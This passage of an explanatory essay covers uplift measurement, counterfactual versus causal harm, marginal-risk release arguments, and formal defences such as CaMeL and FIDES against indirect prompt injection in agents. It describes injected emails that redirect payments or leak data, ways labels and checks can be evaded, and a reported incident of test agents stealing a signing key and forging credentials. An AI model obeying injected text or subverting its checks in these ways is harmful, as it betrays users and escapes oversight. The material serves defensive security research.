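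Comparing averages also does not show how many people the model helped. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study the equivalent problem in medicine. They count a treatment as harming a patient if the patient does worse than they would have under a baseline treatment. In their example, four patients each face two decisions between surgery and medication. Always choosing surgery gives the best total outcome, 30, but causes harm in half the cases. Using medication for the second decision lowers the total only to 29 and halves the rate of harm.

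In this example, we know each patient's outcome under both treatments. In reality, each patient receives only one treatment at a time, so even a perfect trial cannot show how often the other would have been better. To estimate the rate of harm, Li and colleagues have to assume how closely a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. They recommend trying a range of assumptions because this relationship cannot be determined from data.

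The same uncertainty applies to uplift. In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of people without them. Sampling error aside, these figures could mean that models made no difference to almost anyone. They could also mean that all 5.2% succeeded only because of the models, while another 6.6% failed because of them, though nothing in the trial suggests this extreme case. For a teacher, those losses would offset the gains, but for a company worried about attacks, the people who failed would not make the newly capable ones less dangerous.

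Real attackers also differ from study volunteers. Participants in the laboratory trial were mostly undergraduates. They received four hours of training with language models and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could practise for years. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find.

Skill at using models may matter as much as skill in biology. In the laboratory trial, about 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. In the computer-based study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so those novices were not getting all the help the models could give. If people get better at using a model, its uplift can rise without any change to the model.

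New models raise a similar problem, because a trial can take months and developers release models more often than that. The models in the laboratory trial were already more than a year old by late 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of new models from their scores on automated tests, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a threshold set in advance. The nine evaluations on their list are too few to produce a reliable formula for predicting uplift. The link between test scores and practical help may also be weak, since Hong and colleagues chose models with high scores on biology tests and still found only a modest benefit.

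Trials must also use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one substitute predict results on similar tasks before relying on it. They give an R² above 0.25 as an example of strong enough prediction, meaning that the substitute explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. That would be useful for research, but it could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

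Differential privacy avoids these problems because its limit follows from the mechanism and holds for every adversary, including those nobody thought to test. No comparable proof exists for uplift. A trial with many participants and a fair comparison group can justify confidence only about similar people using the same model on the same tasks.

### When someone else would have helped

Measuring uplift against other available tools also assumes the *counterfactual* view of harm, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Li and colleagues use a version of this definition, and it usually agrees with common sense. But when one act pre-empts another that would have done the same damage, the definition strangely implies that the first act did no harm.

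Suppose an attacker asks a company's model for dangerous instructions, receives them and uses them. If the model had refused, the attacker would have gotten the same instructions from a rival's model. The victims would have been just as badly off, so on the counterfactual view the first model's answer did not harm them. The rival did not harm them either, because nobody asked its model.

A *structural causal model* makes the disagreement precise. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define it as a set of equations that calculate each variable from others and from unobserved background factors. To find out what would have happened under different circumstances, one replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculates the rest. Let A be 1 if the first model gives the instructions and 0 if it refuses, let B be the same for the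 rival, and let H be 1 if the attack happens. The equations are

B = 1 − A and H = max(A, B)

In the actual case, A is 1, so B is 0 and H is 1. Setting A to 0 changes B to 1 but leaves H at 1, so the counterfactual comparison shows no difference to the victims.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a causal definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default, such as not being attacked. They use an account of causation that allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the act changes. The rival's model actually gave no instructions, so B can stay at 0. If A then changes to 0, H also becomes 0. The first company's answer therefore caused the attack and harmed the victims, even though refusing would not have saved them.

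A company that defends releasing a model by saying that attackers could get the same help elsewhere is making a counterfactual argument. If the company has its facts right, this is a good reason to think that withholding the model would not prevent attacks. Withholding it would also deprive honest users of the model. But the argument is a poor answer to the charge that the model helped cause an attack. Lee and colleagues rejected the same excuse for copyright infringement.

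The counterfactual argument also fails when every company uses it. In the example, each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because its refusal alone would change nothing. But if both refused, the attack would not happen.

Differential privacy prevents small effects from concealing a large one in this way, because the limits for individual records add up to a limit for the whole group, as they did for the ten people who shared a house. They add up because each record's limit holds whatever the other records contain, so it still applies after the other nine have changed. A marginal-risk argument applies only when the rivals' models are available. For such arguments to add up across companies, each company would have to show that its model gives little help whatever its rivals have released, even if they have released nothing.

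A sequence of releases creates the same difficulty. Suppose each new open-weight model makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, and nobody considers 10% material. After ten releases, the attacker is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first, and after twenty, 6.7 times, although every developer compared its model with the latest alternatives and found no material increase.

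A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. A company that compares its model with the tools of 2021 cannot excuse that model by pointing to a rival's from 2026, and gradual increases remain visible. But every capable model may eventually exceed such a threshold, including one that adds nothing to what people can already download. The comparison also becomes harder to test. Hong and colleagues could block language models for half of their participants, but those participants still had the rest of the internet as it was in 2025.

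Anthropic moved towards marginal-risk reasoning in February 2026. It had previously committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful companies paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. Its policy still requires it to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

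These rules make the argument harder to use casually, but they do not stop companies from excusing one another. Anthropic addresses this with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case nobody else could provide the same help, so the marginal risk and the absolute risk would be the same.

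## Agents: limits on what untrusted text can cause

Nobody can yet prove a limit on uplift, but some proofs are possible for AI agents. This is because an agent can act only through tools, such as email or a payment service, and ordinary software can check each request to use one.

Suppose Priya asks her assistant to summarise her email. In one message, a stranger instructs the assistant to forward her private mail. The assistant receives her request and the stranger's message as text, and may obey both. Security researchers call this an *indirect prompt injection*.

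A company can train its model to ignore such instructions, or use a classifier to detect them. Training can make attacks much less likely to succeed. *SecPO* (2026) reports that the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked 13.3% of the time on its model, compared with 94.0% on an earlier model trained for the same purpose. But a lower success rate doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks got past one combination of defences every time and past twelve other defences with similar ease.

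These defences depend on recognising a malicious message or action. A semantic rule instead limits what the stranger's text can influence and which of Priya's data can reach the stranger, no matter how innocent the text looks.

### Noninterference

Both limits are versions of *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined for computer systems with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. Take any sequence of commands w, and let w′ be the same sequence without the first group's commands. Then for every user u in the second group,

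what u sees after w = what u sees after w′

For example, suppose commands to create, edit or delete a file do not interfere with u. If the file did not exist at the start, the system must always report to u that it doesn't exist, whatever other people have done since.

When the goal is to keep Priya's data secret, the first group is whatever supplies the data and u is the stranger. When the goal is to protect her payments, the first group is the stranger and u is the payment service.

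An inspector cannot establish noninterference from one record of what a system did. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) contrasts noninterference with a rule against writing to the network after reading a file. One record can show that a system broke that rule, but whether a record is acceptable under noninterference depends on what the system would have done without the secret commands. The paper describes a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit, and a record showing an output of 1 could come from either system.

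Noninterference resembles differential privacy with an ε of zero, but an agent that satisfies it can still be useful, because it removes the influence of only some of the agent's inputs. The assistant can follow Priya's request and use her address book while the stranger's email has no effect on her payments.

### Labels and a check outside the model

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, enforce versions of noninterference by *information-flow control*, which tracks where data came from and where it may go. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL. Microsoft researchers describe FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025).

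FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dana another, only Bob and Carl may read a text based on both. Because nobody can trace exactly how a model uses its input, FIDES assumes that everything the model has read affects everything it writes next.

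Before each use of a tool, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. The program never interprets the email, so no wording in the email can make it allow a payment.

Once the model reads one untrusted email, however, everything it writes is untrusted, and the policy blocks most useful actions. Both designs avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the contents of emails in variables that the planning model never sees. When the program needs a summary, a second, *quarantined* model with no tools reads the emails. *Can CaMeLs Talk?*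 (2026) extends the design to systems of several agents.

FIDES lets its planning model open a variable, but reading the text inside it restricts what the agent may do next. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) shows that a monitor must withdraw an agent's permissions before the agent first reads untrusted text.

### A summary and a payment

Suppose Priya asks the assistant to summarise today's email, send the summary to her manager Tom, and pay $400 to the caterer in her address book. The stranger's email tells the assistant to pay the stranger instead. The planning model, which sees only Priya's request, writes a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, sends the summary to Tom and pays the caterer.

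| Part of an action | Source | Label | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom as recipient of the summary | Priya's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Text of the summary | Emails | Untrusted | Either |
| Decision to pay $400 | Priya's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| Caterer as recipient of the payment | Address book | Trusted | Trusted |

If the program tried to pay an account number taken from an email, the check would block the payment because the recipient would be untrusted. If the assistant is run twice with the same request and the same random choices, but a different email from the stranger, the payment will be the same in both runs, though the summary may differ.

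The stranger can still spoil the summary. Costa and colleagues mention an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. An email could also lead the model to write that the caterer has a new bank account. Tom might believe this and send money there himself, which the guarantee doesn't prevent because it covers only payments the assistant makes.

If Priya asked the assistant to pay the invoices in her inbox, the same policy would force it to stop or ask her, because the recipients would have to come from emails. FIDES partly addresses tasks like this by restricting the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, to check whether anyone has asked for a meeting, the planning model can limit the answer to yes or no. A policy may accept that answer even though it comes from an untrusted email, because the answer carries only one bit of information.

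FIDES's formal guarantee for secrets is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues prove *explicit secrecy*, which means that for any fixed sequence of actions, changing the secret data does not change what the adversary can read. But the secret may still affect which actions the agent takes. If Priya tells her assistant to accept a stranger's invitation only if she is free, its reply reveals something about her calendar. To prevent this, FIDES would in effect have to forbid public actions after the agent had used any secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Their proof also ignores what an adversary could learn from the timing of actions.

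### Security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. A filter that removed unnecessary tools reduced this to 20, and FIDES with its policy checks switched off allowed 21. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or a basic agent that did not hide any text. So the checks provide the security, and hiding text mainly lets the agent complete more tasks while the checks are on.

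The researchers reached zero successful attacks after correcting the benchmark's scores by hand. Some of the attacks they excluded had made the agent do something the policy allowed, such as sending a Slack message without a link. Zero therefore means no attack broke the policy, and a weak policy could produce the same score. The researchers had also labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company protecting a real mailbox couldn't label data this way, because it has no list of future attacks.

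The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks and hidden text reduced completion from 84% to 50%, on a simple average of the four settings. Some of this loss was intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The rest came mostly from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's result for travel from 41% to 68%.

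Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% for designs of this kind.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with undefended agents are unfair, because companies usually make those agents ask a person before every consequential action. So they counted the tasks that agents could finish without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini, a basic agent finished 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, finished 59.1%, because it takes the policy into account when planning. Asking less often may also make each request more effective, since people who see too many tend to approve them without thinking.

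In a second benchmark, which used simulated websites, attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which never had to ask for approval. But the tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent did not need to read any untrusted text.

### What reaches the model and what it repeats

Some companies simply tell a model which data to keep secret. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared this with removing the data before the model sees it. They studied a *dataspace*, in which organisations exchange data under contracts that software enforces. Their agents answered questions about certificates of origin, which are trade documents, under a contract that protected the identities of the goods' exporter, producer and recipient. They tested nine configurations of models from Anthropic, OpenAI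 and Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Protection | Protected value reached the model | Value in answers to ordinary tasks | Value in answers to adversarial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | 439 of 439 | 5 of 220 | 56 of 219 |
| Control over which tools the model can see | 439 of 439 | 3 of 220 | 54 of 219 |
| Software that removes protected fields | 0 of 439 | 0 of 220 | 0 of 219 |

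With only an instruction, the protected value always reached the model because nothing removed it. How often the models then leaked it varied greatly. The small Qwen model produced 47 of the 56 leaks in adversarial tasks, while three of the nine configurations produced none. A company that scored only final answers would have found no problem with those three, even though they had received the value in every trial. In a separate set of 895 adversarial trials, 52 answers contained a protected value, and 27 of those quoted the value while refusing to reveal it.

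Removing a value before the model sees it also prevents leaks through harmless replies, unless other data reveal the value. Removal did not reduce the models' success on ordinary tasks, which was 219 out of 220 with every kind of protection.

But the software was given the names of the fields to remove. Lee and Lee also tried documents in which the protected value appeared in free text or a scan, or could be inferred from other fields. The value leaked in all seven of these cases where their scoring method could detect a leak. Real trade documents contain plenty of free text, and Lee and Lee do not know how many have this problem.

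### An adversary's advantage

Cryptographers define security as a game and measure how much better an adversary can do than some baseline. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) do the same for AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They use a yes-or-no function φ that takes a request, any accompanying data and the system's result, and returns yes if the result is correct, useful and harmless. A system is *p-complete* if φ returns yes with probability at least p when nobody interferes.

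In the security game, the adversary has stated powers, such as seeing the model, altering its training data or planting text in what it reads. The adversary wins if φ returns no, and the advantage is

advantage = Pr(adversary wins) − (1 − p)

Suppose Priya's assistant gives bad results 5% of the time without interference, so p is 0.95. If a stranger's emails raise that rate to 30%, the stranger's advantage is 0.25. Subtracting the counterfactual baseline, 1 − p, keeps the assistant's ordinary mistakes from counting toward the advantage. A system is secure at level ε against these powers if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε. The definition excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

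This ε covers every efficient adversary with the stated powers, but nobody can calculate it for a real assistant because φ is, as Villa and colleagues accept, "not implementable". A test therefore needs a substitute for φ. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the planted text contains an instruction to write a long random string. If the string appears in the reply, the planted text almost certainly caused it. This test would not detect an attack that changed the recipient of a payment without printing the string.

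The function φ also evaluates one run at a time. Noninterference compares runs with different secrets, so it is an exception to Villa and colleagues' conclusion that all confidentiality problems reduce to making sure that the request, data and result satisfy φ. For example, a list of random numbers could satisfy φ and still help an adversary work out a PIN. The game specifies the adversary as carefully as a semantic definition should, but its test for winning is closer to a perfect judge model.

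*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) avoids φ by comparing an agent with a reference agent that performs the same task but cannot be injected. The paper's basic definition lets the agent distinguish between two secrets only if the reference agent could do so on some input. This can permit a large leak when, for example, the task is to check whether a guessed PIN is right. The reference agent reveals one yes or no per guess, but the right guess would let it distinguish any two PINs. An injected agent that sends out the whole PIN at once can therefore meet the definition. The paper also gives a strictly stronger definition.

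### Who writes the labels and the policy

A proof that an agent follows its policy is useful only if the policy and labels are right. Villa and colleagues point out that people have to assign FIDES's policies to tools by hand. Some other systems have a language model write the policy, which gives attackers another model to manipulate.

Changing a label can matter as much as changing the policy. Lee and Lee tested six edits that moved a protected field into a less sensitive class without changing the policy's text. All six changed which requests the system allowed. A checker that examined only policy changes missed all of them, and a human reviewer could mistake such an edit for a correction. Lee and Lee recommend letting an agent propose labels but requiring a person to approve them.

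Permitted exceptions create another weakness. Prudentia can prompt Priya to *endorse* an untrusted email, which makes its contents trusted. If the email lists ten jobs, she approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if she overlooks a planted instruction, the agent may follow it without further checks. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects an agent's stored memories, has a narrower exception. Its machine-checked proof shows that an untrusted value can reach a sensitive action only if the user endorsed that exact value for that exact action. The proof does not cover the choice of tool or cases where the displayed text misleads the user.

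Small exceptions can also add up. FIDES gives a combination of yes-or-no answers the same label as a single one. A ten-digit account number contains about 33 bits, so 34 such answers could encode one without changing the label. A legitimate plan is unlikely to need that many questions, but the label alone would not prevent them. *Trident* (2026) instead gives untrusted text a budget and proves a limit on how far that text can steer the agent's plan. If the budget is zero, the plan satisfies noninterference.

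Agents that check each action separately, without tracking data between actions, have the same weakness as filters on single replies. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes attacks in which a series of permitted actions does something the user never authorised. In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer excluded a related problem from their theory, in which people infer unauthorised information from information they are allowed to see.

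The proofs also assume that every action goes through the check and that nobody has tampered with the check. Lee and Lee discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test without direct internet access, communicated with each other through a software package server. The agents later stole the server's signing key and forged administrator credentials. A policy program would offer little protection against an agent that could compromise it in the same way.

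None of these designs would stop a model from explaining something dangerous that it learned in training. FIDES can label an email when it arrives, but a model's knowledge has no label, and treating all of it as secret would block its harmless uses too. The user is also trusted in these designs, so they offer no protection when the user is the adversary.
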